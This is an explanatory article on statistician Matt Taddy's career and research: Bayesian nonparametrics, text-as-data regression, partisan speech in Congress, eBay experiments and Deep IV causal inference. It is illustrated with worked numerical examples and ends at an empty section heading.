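# Matt Taddy: statistician, Chicago Booth professor and Amazon executive

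## Who is Matt Taddy, and what was the training in Bayesian statistics?

Matt Taddy is a statistician and a vice president at Amazon. Between 2008 and 2018, Taddy taught econometrics and statistics at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, and later in that decade also worked at eBay and Microsoft. According to *About Matt Taddy*, an author biography from the bookseller Porchlight Books, Taddy also developed Booth's data science curriculum. The dates in the table come from Taddy's January 2018 curriculum vitae (Taddy, 2018).

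| Years | Degree or post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | BA, philosophy and mathematics | McGill University, Montréal |
| 2005 | MS, mathematical statistics | McGill University, Montréal |
| June 2008 | PhD, applied mathematics and statistics | University of California, Santa Cruz |
| 2008–2012 | Assistant Professor | Chicago Booth |
| 2012–2016 | Associate Professor | Chicago Booth |
| 2014–2016 | Research Fellow | eBay |
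| 2016–2018 | Professor of Econometrics and Statistics | Chicago Booth |
| 2016–2017 | Principal Researcher | Microsoft Research |
| 2017 | Head of Economics and Data Science for Business AI | Microsoft |
| Since 2018 | Vice President | Amazon |

According to *Matt Taddy*, a page on the company-profile site The Org, Taddy has worked in supply chain technology at Amazon since 2023. The page also mistakenly describes Taddy as still pursuing a doctorate. Taddy's CV dates the doctorate to June 2008, and the entry *Matthew Alan Taddy* at the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online register of doctorates and their supervisors, also gives 2008.

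A Bayesian statistician starts with a probability distribution over whatever is unknown, called the prior, and updates it with data. Suppose a shopkeeper guesses that one visitor in five buys something, and holds that guess about as firmly as if two of ten earlier visitors had bought something. If 30 of the next 90 visitors buy, adding them to the two in ten gives 32 buyers in 100, so the best estimate rises from 20 to 32 percent. The updated distribution, called the posterior, also shows how uncertain that estimate is.

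Econometrics is statistics for economic questions, especially whether one thing causes another or is only correlated with it. Machine learning algorithms learn to predict from data, and people judge them by how well they predict data they have not seen. Causal inference means estimating what would change if someone acted differently. A pattern that gives good predictions can be very misleading about causes. If a shop raises the price of umbrellas whenever it rains, its records will show high prices and high sales together, and an algorithm can use the price to predict sales accurately. But if the shop concluded that higher prices increase sales and raised them on a dry day, it would lose money.

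### The dissertation

Taddy trained in Bayesian statistics at Santa Cruz, supervised by Athanasios Kottas, who had come there from Duke University in 2002 and began teaching a course on Bayesian nonparametrics in spring 2004. Taddy's dissertation, *Bayesian Nonparametric Analysis of Conditional Distributions and Inference for Poisson Point Processes*, uses the same tool for the two problems in its title.

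The form of an ordinary statistical model is fixed in advance. A bell curve, for example, is described by only two numbers, its centre and its width, even after a million observations. Bayesian nonparametrics is the family of Bayesian models whose complexity can grow with the data. In the lecture slides *Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Fox (2013) describes a model that allows infinitely many clusters, of which any given data set occupies only a few.

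The usual prior for such a model is the Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over probability distributions. It is usually pictured as breaking a stick of length one. Breaking off half gives a first piece of length 0.5, breaking off 40 percent of the remainder gives a second of 0.2, breaking off half of the remaining 0.3 gives a third of 0.15, and so on without end. The length of each piece becomes the weight on a value drawn at random from a "base" distribution, the modeller's rough first guess. The fractions broken off are also random, with an average of 1/(1 + α), where α is a number that the modeller sets or learns from the data. An α of 1 tends to give a few large pieces, and an α of 9 many small ones.

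The result is a list of isolated values with weights, which is a poor description of something smooth like company expenses. In a Dirichlet process mixture, the modeller therefore places a smooth bump, often a bell curve, at each value and adds up the bumps according to their weights. Observations cluster on the bumps. Before seeing the data, the expected number of occupied bumps among n observations is roughly α log((α + n)/α), so the model gets more complicated as data arrive, but slowly. With α = 1, the formula gives between four and five bumps for 100 observations and about nine for 10,000.

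Ordinary regression estimates the average of an outcome y for a given x. Quantile regression estimates another point of y's conditional distribution, such as the level that 90 percent of outcomes stay below. This is useful because the factors that affect high outcomes may differ from those that affect typical ones. Researchers commonly fit a separate curve for each percentile, but these curves can cross, which would put the 90th percentile below the median.

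Taddy and Kottas (2007), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Approach to Inference for Quantile Regression*, went about it differently. They used a Dirichlet process mixture to model x and y jointly. Think of the joint density f(x, y) as a hilly landscape, with x running east and y running north. Cut through it at one value of x, rescale the cut so that its area is one, and the result is the whole distribution of y at that x:

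f(y | x) = f(x, y) / f(x)

Any quantile can then be read off the cut, and since they all come from the same cut, they cannot cross. The method also fits curves automatically. Each bell-shaped bump implies a straight-line relation between x and y, but different bumps dominate at different values of x, so the overall line bends. Kottas, Krnjajic and Taddy also developed a more conventional version, with a flexible curve plus a flexible error term, in a companion report, *Model-based approaches to nonparametric Bayesian quantile regression* (2007). Taddy and Kottas thought that version was hard to extend beyond a single explanatory variable.

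Taddy and Kottas tried two very different priors on simulated data and got strikingly similar curves. This result addresses a common worry about Bayesian methods, that the prior determines the answer. Sample size mattered more. With 200 data points, their estimate of the outcome's distribution at one chosen input value was too far to the right, and with 2,000 it was close to the truth.

Taddy and Kottas then applied the method to 185 Japanese chemical firms on the Tokyo stock exchange. The outcome was sales and administrative expenses relative to sales, a stand-in for spending that benefits managers privately. The explanatory variables were the firm's debt ratio, assets, age and the share of the company held by its ten largest shareholders. For that last variable, the median and 90th-percentile curves looked clearly different, which an analysis of averages would have missed. Debt and shareholder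 concentration also interacted, whereas an earlier analysis of the same data by Horowitz and Lee had assumed that the effects simply add up. The method requires heavy computation because it needs the density over a fine grid of values, and the grid grows very quickly with the number of variables. Taddy and Kottas therefore recommended it for problems with a moderate number of them. *General Bayesian Quantile Regression for Counts via Generative Modeling* (2024) still cites their work for its own joint model of outcome and explanatory variables.

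### Events on a map

The second half of the dissertation's title concerns events scattered over time or space. Kottas (2010), in *Nonparametric mixture modeling for Poisson processes*, gives traffic engineering, software reliability and forestry among the applications. A Poisson point process is the basic model for such data, and it makes two assumptions. The number of events in any area follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. And given how many events there are, each one falls independently according to the same density over the map. The intensity at a place, meaning the expected number of events per unit of area, is therefore a total count times a density:

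λ(x) = Λ × f(x)

Suppose the expected number of robberies in a city of 100 square kilometres is Λ = 100 a week. Forty percent happen in a centre of four square kilometres, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 96. The intensity is then 40/4 = 10 robberies per square kilometre in the centre and 60/96, or about 0.6, in the outskirts. In a central neighbourhood of a fifth of a square kilometre, the expected number is two a week, and the chance of none is e⁻², about 14 percent. The chance of none in a neighbourhood of the same size in the outskirts is 88 percent. If the city's total rises to 120 and the pattern doesn't change, every intensity rises by a fifth. The centre's intensity drops to 7.5 if its share falls to 30 percent while the total stays at 100.

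The two factors can be estimated separately, because the number of events carries all the information about Λ and their locations carry the information about f. Estimating f means estimating a density of unknown shape, which is what a Dirichlet process mixture is for. Kottas had already used this approach with Bruno Sansó in 2007. Taddy and Kottas (2010), in *Mixture Modeling for Marked Poisson Processes*, extended it to events with "marks", which are whatever is recorded along with the location, such as a tree's species and trunk size or the product that a customer chose. They modeled location and marks with one joint mixture, so the distribution of marks at any given place comes from conditioning on that place, as in the quantile work.

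The choice of bump matters because a map has edges. Bell curves transformed to fit inside the observation window are easy to compute with, but they force the intensity to zero at the boundary. Beta densities, a flexible family of curves on a bounded interval, can stay high up to the edge but are slower to fit. Taddy and Kottas recommended beta densities for processes with many events near the boundary. Kottas has continued to use the construction for marks, as in *Erlang mixture modeling for Poisson process intensities* (2021), which combines it with a different mixture for the timing of events.

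After moving to Chicago, Taddy, working alone, applied the method to crime. Taddy (2010), *Autoregressive Mixture Models for Dynamic Spatial Poisson Processes*, uses weekly maps of violent crime in Cincinnati. A single week of incidents provides little evidence, but the previous week's map should help estimate the current one. Taddy again modeled the totals separately from the densities. The weekly totals follow a dynamic linear model, a standard tool for a quantity that drifts over time. For the densities, Taddy invented a way to correlate the shares broken off the stick from one week to the next. If the first break took half the stick this week, it will probably take about half next week. Each week, taken alone, still has an ordinary Dirichlet process prior, and linking the densities over time adds only one correlation parameter.

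The method produces a crime map of Cincinnati that an analyst can update with each week's incidents and project forward, without refitting the entire history. The updating works by sequential Monte Carlo, in which the computer tracks many candidate versions of the model and keeps the ones that fit the new data best. The article is mainly a contribution to method, with the crime data as its motivating case. The model estimates how many incidents to expect and where, but does not explain what causes them.

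### Laboratories, fish and transistors

Taddy spent much of the doctorate in government laboratories. Taddy's CV lists graduate research posts at Los Alamos (2006), Sandia (2006–2007) and Lawrence Livermore (2007), the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, then at NASA's Ames Research Center (2007) and the National Marine Fisheries Service's Center for Stock Assessment Research (2007–2008).

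The fisheries post matches the subject of *Markov switching Dirichlet process mixture regression* (Kottas and Taddy, 2009). Fisheries scientists want to know how many young fish a given stock of adults will produce, and the answer can change when the ecosystem shifts from one state to another. Kottas and Taddy assumed a small, known number of states, with the chance of moving to a new state depending on the current one (a Markov chain). Within each state, they modelled adults and young fish jointly with a separate Dirichlet process mixture, which lets the relation between them be curved and differ from state to state.

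In the Sandia work, Taddy, Herbert Lee and colleagues wanted to tune a computer simulator of transistors under a pulse of radiation until its output matched real experiments (*Bayesian Guided Pattern Search for Robust Local Optimization*, 2008). Lee was a professor at Santa Cruz, and the other two authors, Genetha Gray and Joshua Griffin, were on Sandia's staff. The simulator had 38 tuning parameters. Engineers could fix 30 of them in advance, which left eight to search over, and each trial run took most of a minute.

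Sandia's existing method, pattern search, tries points around the best one so far, moves if it finds an improvement and otherwise shortens its step. It is quick, but it can settle on a mediocre solution when a much better one lies elsewhere. Taddy and colleagues ran a statistical model alongside it, which used all the runs so far to predict the simulator's error at untried points. They ranked those points by expected improvement. Suppose the best error so far is 10. One candidate will give 9.5 for certain, an improvement of 0.5. Another is equally likely to give 6 or 16. Its average is 11, which is worse than the current best, but a result of 16 would only waste a run and counts as zero improvement. Its expected improvement is therefore (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and it is tried first. This ranking favors points that look good and points about which little is known.

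For one transistor, the combined method needed 962 runs and 14 hours, while pattern search alone needed 6,823 runs and 95 hours to reach practically the same solution. For the second transistor, the combined method was slower, taking 18 hours compared with 10 for pattern search alone. Its advantage is therefore more in reliability than in speed. On a standard test function with 18 equally good best points, pattern search alone ended at an inferior point in two runs out of ten, while the combined method always found one of the best. Taddy and colleagues published the work in *Technometrics* in 2009.

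### Dynamic trees

The Sandia project used a statistical model called a "treed Gaussian process", which divides the space of inputs into regions and fits a separate smooth surface in each. Lee had developed it with Robert Gramacy, and by 2009 Gramacy and Taddy were both assistant professors at Chicago Booth. With Nicholas Polson, a professor there, they tried to address the model's main weakness, the amount of computation it needs. The work of fitting a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight, and the usual methods have to refit the model from scratch for each new observation.

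In *Dynamic Trees for Learning and Design*, Taddy, Gramacy and Polson (2009) kept the tree but replaced the smooth surfaces with much simpler constants or straight lines. A regression tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (is the temperature above 20 degrees?) that ends in a "leaf", which holds the constant or line used for prediction. Their new step was to let the tree change over time. Each new observation falls into one leaf, where only three things can happen: the tree can stay as it is, prune that leaf and its neighbouring branch so that the node above them becomes a leaf, or grow by splitting the leaf in two.

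The model first gives the three moves equal probability, adjusted for the shape of the tree each would produce. A leaf at depth D splits with prior probability a(1 + D)⁻ᵇ. With a = 0.95 and b = 2, for example, the probability is 95 percent at the root, 24 percent one level down and 11 percent at the next, so deep trees need strong support from the data. The model then uses the observed outcome to raise or lower the probability of each move.

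A single tree that changes only locally could easily get stuck with a bad early split, so the algorithm keeps many trees, called particles, much as in the Cincinnati work. It copies trees that predicted the new observation well, tends to drop those that predicted it poorly, and then makes a separate small change to each remaining tree. Averaging over the trees gives the prediction and a measure of its uncertainty.

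The method gives up smoothness, since a single tree's predictions jump at the border between two leaves, but it can handle surfaces that are flat in one region and vary sharply in another. The standard Gaussian process assumes the same behaviour everywhere. Taddy and colleagues reported better results than commonly used methods with a fraction of the computation, on examples they chose, which included searching for optima and choosing which experiment to run next. The journal version appeared in 2011, when Taddy was three years into the Chicago post and had also begun to work on text.

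## What did Taddy do at Chicago Booth?

At Booth, Taddy worked mainly on statistical methods for text. Text is hard to analyze statistically because there are so many possible texts. *Text as Data* (2019), a survey Taddy wrote with Matthew Gentzkow and Bryan Kelly, gives the example of thirty-word Twitter messages that use only the thousand most common English words. There are 1,000³⁰ possible messages, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gentzkow, who studies media and politics, and Kelly, a financial economist, were Taddy's colleagues at Booth. The survey divides the analysis of text into three steps. The analyst turns each document into a row of numbers, uses the numbers to predict something about the document (such as its author's party), and uses that prediction in an ordinary economic analysis.

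For the first step, most analysts ignore word order and count words or short phrases. This makes the problem much smaller, but it is still large. One of Taddy's data sets has 6,147 restaurant reviews and 2,978 different two-word phrases. The average review has about 90 words, so at least 97 percent of its counts are zero. An ordinary regression of the star rating on the counts would need 2,978 coefficients, and many of the phrases appear in only a handful of reviews. Collecting more reviews helps only partly, because new text also brings new phrases.

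### Multinomial inverse regression

In *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* (2010), Taddy presented a method that first predicts a text's words from its rating, instead of predicting the rating from the words. The journal version appeared in 2013.

Call the rating, or whatever other attribute is of interest, y. The method treats a document as a series of independent draws from a bag of words, which makes the counts multinomial, and it lets the contents of the bag depend on y:

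probability of word j = exp(a_j + b_j·y) / (the sum of the same expression over all words)

Here a_j sets how common the word is in general, and b_j sets how much more common it becomes as y rises. The reversal makes the data much more compact. If all five-star reviews draw their words from the same bag, the analyst can add up their word counts. Doing the same for each rating turns 6,147 reviews into five rows.

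There are still thousands of b_j to estimate, and most words have nothing to do with the rating. Taddy therefore added a penalty for every b_j that differs from zero, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The usual penalty, the lasso, rises in proportion to the size of the coefficient, so it also shrinks the large coefficients that matter most. Taddy's version, the "gamma-lasso", gives each coefficient its own Bayesian prior, which leads to a penalty of s·log(1 + |b_j|/r). This penalty rises more slowly as the coefficient grows, so it removes weak signals but leaves strong ones almost intact. With s = 1 and r = ½, it rises at a rate of 2 per unit of b_j near zero but only 0.4 at b_j = 2.

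The third step reduces each document to one number, the average b_j of its words. If the model is right, this score contains all the information about y in the words. In the last step, the analyst predicts y with an ordinary regression on the score alone.

Suppose reviews contain only three words, y is 1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one, and every a_j is zero.

| Word | b_j | Share of words in good reviews | Share of words in bad reviews |
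|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 1 | 67% | 9% |
| table | 0 | 24% | 24% |
| cold | −1 | 9% | 67% |

A new review contains "delicious" five times, "table" four times and "cold" once. Its score is (5 × 1 + 4 × 0 − 1 × 1)/10 = 0.4. If 80 percent of earlier reviews with scores around 0.4 were good, this one has a predicted 80 percent chance of being good.

The last regression is needed because the table's word probabilities, taken literally, would give odds of e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, that the review is good. That is far too confident, because real words come in clumps, and a reviewer who has written "delicious" once is likely to write it again. The last regression uses real outcomes, so it can correct for faults in the first model. Taddy relied on this in *Measuring political sentiment on Twitter* (2012), where he used a crude three-point scale with equal steps and let the last regression compensate.

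Taddy tested the method on the restaurant reviews and on speeches by 529 members of the 2005–2006 Congress. In 100 rounds of fitting on one part of the data and predicting the rest, it predicted better and ran faster than almost all the alternatives. Only topic models, which sort words into themes, came close, and they did so on just one of the three tasks and needed 15 to 50 times the computation. In the full set of speeches, the scores put 45 of the 529 members in the wrong party. That data set included only the 1,000 most partisan phrases, which made the task easier than it would be with raw speech. The largest error in predicting how a member's constituents had voted was for Chaka Fattah, a Pennsylvania Democrat, whose score was mostly noise because he had used only two of the phrases, once each.

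### Splitting the work across machines

The denominator in the formula above adds up a term for every word in the vocabulary, so changing one word's coefficient changes the probabilities of all the others, and a computer has to fit all the coefficients together. Adding up documents with the same attributes avoids some of this work, but only when there are one or two attributes. If the analyst also wants to include the reviewer's experience, the type of business and the city, hardly any two documents have the same attributes.

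In *Distributed multinomial regression* (2013, published in a journal in 2015), Taddy removed the denominator using an old result about the Poisson distribution. If the word counts are independent Poisson variables, they are multinomial once their total is known. Taddy fixed each document's size in advance at its actual number of words, m. The expected count of word j is then m·exp(a_j + b_j·y), which doesn't involve any other word. In the three-word example, one machine could fit "delicious", another "table" and a third "cold", without exchanging any information until the end. With enough machines, fitting a vocabulary of 100,000 words takes no longer than fitting one word.

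Taddy applied this method to 215,879 Yelp reviews of 11,535 businesses. The separate fits are an approximation, because they don't require the probabilities of all the words to add up to one. Taddy showed that they give the exact answer in a few simple cases, such as a single yes-or-no attribute, and relied on tests of predictive accuracy for the rest.

Outside those special cases, Taddy's estimator is inconsistent, so its error need not vanish even with unlimited data. Fan, Okar and Shi (2024) addressed this in *Iterative Distributed Multinomial Regression* by repeating the process. After the machines have fitted all the words, a central computer uses the results to correct each document's size term, and the machines fit the words again. Fan and colleagues proved that these rounds converge to the exact answer from any starting point. On the Yelp data, their method converged within a few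 rounds and predicted about as well as existing methods, so the correction matters most to people who want to interpret the coefficients.

### Partisan speech in Congress

Gentzkow had also worked on political language with Jesse Shapiro, another economist at Booth. In 2010 the two published an index of newspapers' political slant, based on whether they used the phrases of congressional Republicans ("death tax") or Democrats ("estate tax"). Taddy originally developed inverse regression to give this index a proper statistical model. The three then studied whether the parties had always spoken so differently.

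Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, used the Congressional Record from 1873 to 2016. They removed very common words and procedural phrases, reduced words to their stems and counted two-word phrases. This left 508,352 different phrases, which 7,732 speakers used 287 million times. A first version, *Measuring Polarization in High-Dimensional Data* (2016), used data only up to 2009.

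They measure partisanship by how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from one phrase. The listener starts at 50–50 and knows how often each party uses each phrase. Partisanship is the average probability that the listener gives to the speaker's true party after hearing the phrase. Suppose there are only two phrases, and Republicans say "death tax" 60 percent of the time and "estate tax" 40 percent, while Democrats do the reverse. A listener who hears "death tax" thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the speaker is a Republican. The listener gives the true party a probability of 0.6 when the speaker uses their party's favourite phrase, which happens 60 percent of the time, and 0.4 otherwise, so partisanship is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. One phrase reveals very little, but a listener can learn more from a whole speech.

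The obvious estimate, which plugs in the observed frequencies, can greatly overstate partisanship. A phrase that someone in Congress said exactly once has been used by only one party, so it looks like a perfect clue to the speaker's party, even if the choice of phrase had nothing to do with politics. If the parties speak identically, so that true partisanship is 0.5, and each phrase occurs n times, the plug-in estimate is about 0.5 + 1/(2n). That is 1 if every phrase occurs once, 0.75 if twice and 0.505 if 100 times. With half a million phrases, many of them rare, the error can be much larger than the real difference between the parties.

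Gentzkow and colleagues showed this by assigning party labels to speakers at random. With random labels, true partisanship is 0.5 in every year, but the plug-in estimate was far higher. It also rose and fell with the amount of recorded speech, and its changes over time closely matched those in the estimates from the real labels. Even dropping 99 percent of the phrases didn't fix the problem. An earlier index by Jensen and colleagues (2012) suggested that the parties' language was at least as polarized in the past as it is now. That index also behaved much the same with random labels, so its high values for the past could be an artifact.

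Gentzkow and colleagues corrected the bias in two ways. The first measures how partisan each speaker's phrases are using only other people's speech. A phrase that only one person used drops out. If two people used it, one's party doesn't predict the other's when party labels are random. The second, which they preferred, is Taddy's distributed regression. It gives every phrase a party coefficient in each session of Congress, with a lasso penalty that pulls the coefficient to zero unless the evidence is strong. It also controls for the speaker's state, region, gender and chamber, and for which party had the majority, so that regional phrases, for example, aren't mistaken for partisan ones. With random labels, both methods gave values close to 0.5.

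The corrected numbers are easiest to understand for a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 of the counted phrases.

| Session of Congress | Chance of guessing the party after one minute |
|---|---|
| 1873–1875 | 54% |
| 1989–1990 | 57% |
| 2007–2009 | 73% |

Partisanship hardly changed for more than a century and then rose sharply. The result held when Gentzkow and colleagues excluded the South, changed the control variables or used other penalties. The increase varied in size but was large in every version.

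Most of the increase came from how the parties talk about a subject rather than which subjects they choose. Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases into 22 topics and found the largest increases in immigration, crime and religion. They estimated that in 2015–2016, Democrats said "climate change" 94 times per 100,000 phrases and Republicans 23 times. For "radical Islam", the figures were zero and 22. A small minority of phrases like these accounts for most of the increase.

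The turning point was the 1994 election, in which Newt Gingrich's Republicans won the House with a platform called the Contract with America. Their consultant Frank Luntz had used focus groups to find wording that appealed to voters. Phrases from the Contract became much more partisan in the following session, and kept becoming more so even as members used them less. Live television is a weaker explanation on its own, because cameras came to the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, well before the increase in partisanship. Gentzkow and colleagues thought television had probably made carefully chosen wording more valuable. They called new techniques of persuasion a likely cause but did not claim to have proved it, and the evidence is mostly that the timing fits.

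Party division in roll-call votes has a different history. By the usual measure, it was about as high in the late nineteenth century as it is today, and its current rise began around 1950. Members who vote more conservatively tend to use more Republican language, but within each party the correlation is only about 0.13.

The criticism by Fan and colleagues applies here too, since the preferred estimates depend on Taddy's shortcut. But Gentzkow and colleagues had tested their estimator on data simulated from the exact model, and it performed well. Their other correction, which doesn't use the shortcut, shows the same sharp rise.

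In *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022) independently repeated part of the study with a different kind of model, using 614,613 Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017. Their model uses no party labels and finds the one dimension that best explains why senators word the same topics differently. They then checked where each party fell along it. The parties were close together in the 1980s, moved apart rapidly from the early 1990s, were furthest apart around 2010 and then moved slightly closer. The published version, *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2025), presents this as a successful replication. The result is good evidence for the recent rise, because a model without party labels can't count chance differences between the parties as real ones in the way the plug-in estimate does. But the data start in 1981 and leave out the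 House, so they don't test the claim about the century before. *Discourse Polarization Increasing in Congressional Speeches*, a working paper that uses standard classification algorithms, finds that between the Clinton years and the Biden years, the parties' speeches became steadily easier to tell apart.

### Patents and the meaning of class

Taddy also used word counts to look for important patents, working with Kelly and two other financial economists, Dimitris Papanikolaou and Amit Seru. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021) compares each patent's text with that of earlier and later patents. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, as one would expect of an invention that others built on. The scores correlate with existing measures of patent quality, such as citations, and go back to 1840, long before patents routinely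 listed citations.

*The Geometry of Culture* (2019), with the sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Evans, used word embeddings instead of counts. An embedding algorithm gives each word a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, so that words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. Subtracting the position of "poor" from that of "rich" gives a direction that represents wealth, and researchers can measure how far any other word lies along it. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans did this for books from each decade of the twentieth century. The relationships among the main dimensions of class, such as wealth, education and taste, stayed fairly stable, except that education became much more closely tied to wealth.

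### Phrase counts and language models

Embeddings are also part of large language models, which can now do much of what Taddy and colleagues did with counts. But researchers still use phrase counts, sometimes to study the language models themselves. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares chatbot text with two sets of 1,000 phrases, one typical of each party in Congress. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scores Reddit comments in a similar way, with phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record. Both papers follow Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2010 index, not Taddy's regression.

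Lists of partisan phrases work less well outside Congress. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), a model built on 1,000 such phrases predicted the positions of members of Congress with a correlation of 0.849, but it did not work well on television news. Gentzkow and Shapiro had the same problem in 2010, when their correlation for newspapers was 0.40. A list of phrases will miss a journalist who shares a party's outlook but doesn't use its slogans.

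In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used a language model instead of phrase lists. Tam fed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress into Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and recorded the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A single direction among those numbers separated the parties. Scores along this direction ranked a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic tweet correctly 94.5 percent of the time. As in inverse regression, each text gets one score, but this score can reflect context and word order as well as vocabulary. When Tam shifted the model's internal numbers along this direction as it wrote, its political stance changed, in some cases to the opposite side.

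Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) places legislators' online messages and newsletters on a left–right scale based on their wording, and uses language-model classifiers to sort the same messages by purpose. It finds that the messages have become more partisan and more negative on every platform.

### Teaching and textbooks

Taddy taught an MBA course at Booth called Big Data. It covered regression with very many variables, classification, clustering, text analysis and estimating causal effects. Students worked through real data sets in the programming language R. Taddy's CV lists two teaching awards from Booth in 2016: the Emory Williams award, which students choose, and the McKinsey award, which the faculty choose.

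The textbook *Business Data Science* (2019) covers much of the same material. It teaches machine learning and econometrics together, on the view that a business needs both to predict what will happen and to know what its decisions would change. Taddy adapted part of it for a chapter on the economics of AI. He wrote a later, more introductory textbook, *Modern Business Analytics*, with Leslie Hendrix, who teaches at the University of South Carolina, and Matthew Harding, an economist at the University of California, Irvine.

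## What did Taddy do at eBay and Microsoft, and how did Taddy explain AI to economists?

From 2014 to 2016, while teaching at Booth, Taddy was a research fellow at eBay. Companies like eBay constantly test changes to their websites by showing the new version to a random group of users and the old version to the rest. The difference between the two groups' averages shows whether the change works overall, but the effect can vary a lot from user to user.

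In *A nonparametric Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects in digital experimentation* (2014), Taddy, Matt Gardner, Liyun Chen and David Draper studied this variation in a test with 21 million users. Gardner and Chen worked at eBay, and Draper was at Santa Cruz, where Taddy had studied. For five weeks, eBay showed two-thirds of the users larger pictures, 140 pixels square instead of 96, on the page that lists items they have marked as interesting. The outcome was each user's spending in dollars during the test.

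Most users spent nothing, a few spent a great deal, and many spent exactly $1 or $99. Statisticians often take logarithms of such data, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose a change leads ten users to spend $1 instead of nothing, and one user to spend $900 instead of $1,000. The average of log(spending + 1) goes up, but eBay's users spend $90 less in total. Taddy and colleagues therefore analyzed spending in dollars, using a method that assumes almost nothing about the shape of the data.

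That method is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. The computer gives every observed user a random weight, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of one, and calculates the weighted result. It repeats this with new weights, perhaps a thousand times. Suppose three users spent $0, $0 and $90, an average of $30. With weights of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is 45/2 = $22.50. With weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 2, it is 180/3 = $60. The spread of these averages shows how uncertain the $30 is. The method is a simple relative of the Dirichlet process, with random weights on the observed users instead of on an endless list of values. It can't account for a huge spender who isn't in the sample, so it can fail when a few extreme values dominate.

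### What the larger pictures did

About 13.2 million of the users visited the page during the test. The larger pictures raised their spending by an estimated $1.90 each, with a standard deviation of $0.76, so the effect was very probably positive. After one week and 7.45 million visitors, the estimate had been $3.30 with a standard deviation of $2.04, too uncertain to show whether the pictures raised spending. Spending varied about a thousand times as much as the effect, so even millions of users could be too few for a clear answer.

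Analysts often try to make such estimates more precise by adjusting for what they know about each user. Taddy and colleagues adjusted for about 400 variables and gained practically no precision. They showed mathematically that the adjustment helps only to the extent that the variables explain spending, and these variables explained very little of it.

To see how the effect differed between users, they fitted regression trees. No user saw both versions of the page, so nobody can observe the effect on a single person. Taddy and colleagues got around this by multiplying the spending of users with large pictures by 1.5 and the spending of the others by −3. Since two-thirds of users had large pictures, the average of these numbers is

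⅔ × 1.5 × (spending with large pictures) − ⅓ × 3 × (spending with small pictures)

which is just the difference between the two. A tree that predicts the new numbers therefore predicts the effect.

The resulting tree first split off users who had sold more than 15 fashion items, fewer than 1 percent of all users, and predicted that larger pictures would *reduce* their spending by $38.77. But when Taddy and colleagues fitted 1,000 trees with different random weights, only about 40 percent of them made that split. A company that relied on the single tree could easily have designed a special page for fashion sellers because of noise. Taddy and colleagues recommended averaging over many trees. The averages suggested that the effect was larger for more active users, though less certain.

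### Deep IV: causes without an experiment

After the eBay fellowship, Taddy worked at Microsoft, founding and leading a research project called ALICE in 2016 and 2017. According to Microsoft Research's *Automated Learning and Intelligence for Causation and Economics*, the project combines machine learning with econometrics to automate economic decisions, such as setting prices or judging whether advertising works.

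At eBay, random assignment had separated cause from correlation. A similar experiment would be more expensive for an airline studying how prices affect ticket sales, because the airline would sometimes have to turn passengers away from nearly empty planes and offer steep discounts on nearly full ones. *Deep IV* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn such effects from existing records. Jason Hartford and Kevin Leyton-Brown were at the University of British Columbia, and Greg Lewis was at Microsoft Research with Taddy.

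As with the umbrellas, high prices and high sales go together in the records, because airlines raise prices as planes fill up. A shop can see that it is raining, but an airline that doesn't know about a big conference can't correct for it. An instrumental variable can solve this problem. It is something that shifts the price but affects sales only through the price, and the cost of fuel is a plausible example. Suppose tickets cost either $100 or $200, and the records look like this:

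| | Cheap fuel | Expensive fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flights priced at $100 | 50% | 25% |
| Share of flights priced at $200 | 50% | 75% |
| Average tickets sold at $100 | 75 | 55 |
| Average tickets sold at $200 | 85 | 75 |
| Average tickets sold overall | 80 | 70 |

In both columns, the expensive flights sell more tickets, because they include the flights to conferences. But when fuel becomes expensive, a quarter of the flights move from $100 to $200, and overall sales fall. Let a be the average sales if every flight cost $100, and b the average if every flight cost $200. Then

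0.5a + 0.5b = 80

0.25a + 0.75b = 70

which gives a = 100 and b = 60. Doubling the price loses 40 sales per flight, although a simple comparison suggests a gain of 10 or 20.

The standard method for such problems, two-stage least squares, assumes straight-line relations and customers who all react to prices in the same way. Deep IV uses two neural networks instead. The first learns the distribution of prices for a given fuel cost and circumstances such as the date, which in the example means the first two rows of the table. When the price can take any value, this network produces a mixture of bell curves, much like the mixtures in Taddy's dissertation.

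In the second step, another network learns how many tickets the airline would sell at each price. For every flight in the records, the computer averages this network's predictions over the price distribution from the first step. It then adjusts the network to bring those averages as close as possible to actual sales. In symbols, it minimises the sum over all flights of

(y − ∫ h(p, x) dF(p | x, z))²

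where y is sales, p the price, x the known circumstances, z the fuel cost, F the distribution of prices and h the predicted sales. The price that the airline actually charged plays no part in the second step, because it partly reflects the hidden conference.

If the first network memorised every flight's price, the second step would become ordinary prediction, and the conference would bias the answer again. Hartford and colleagues guard against this by checking each network on flights left out of its training. But such checks can't show that the instrument is valid. If expensive fuel also makes people fly instead of drive, it affects ticket sales directly, and the answer will be wrong. In an earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016) said that researchers usually have to assume the instrument has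 no such direct effect.

### How well Deep IV worked

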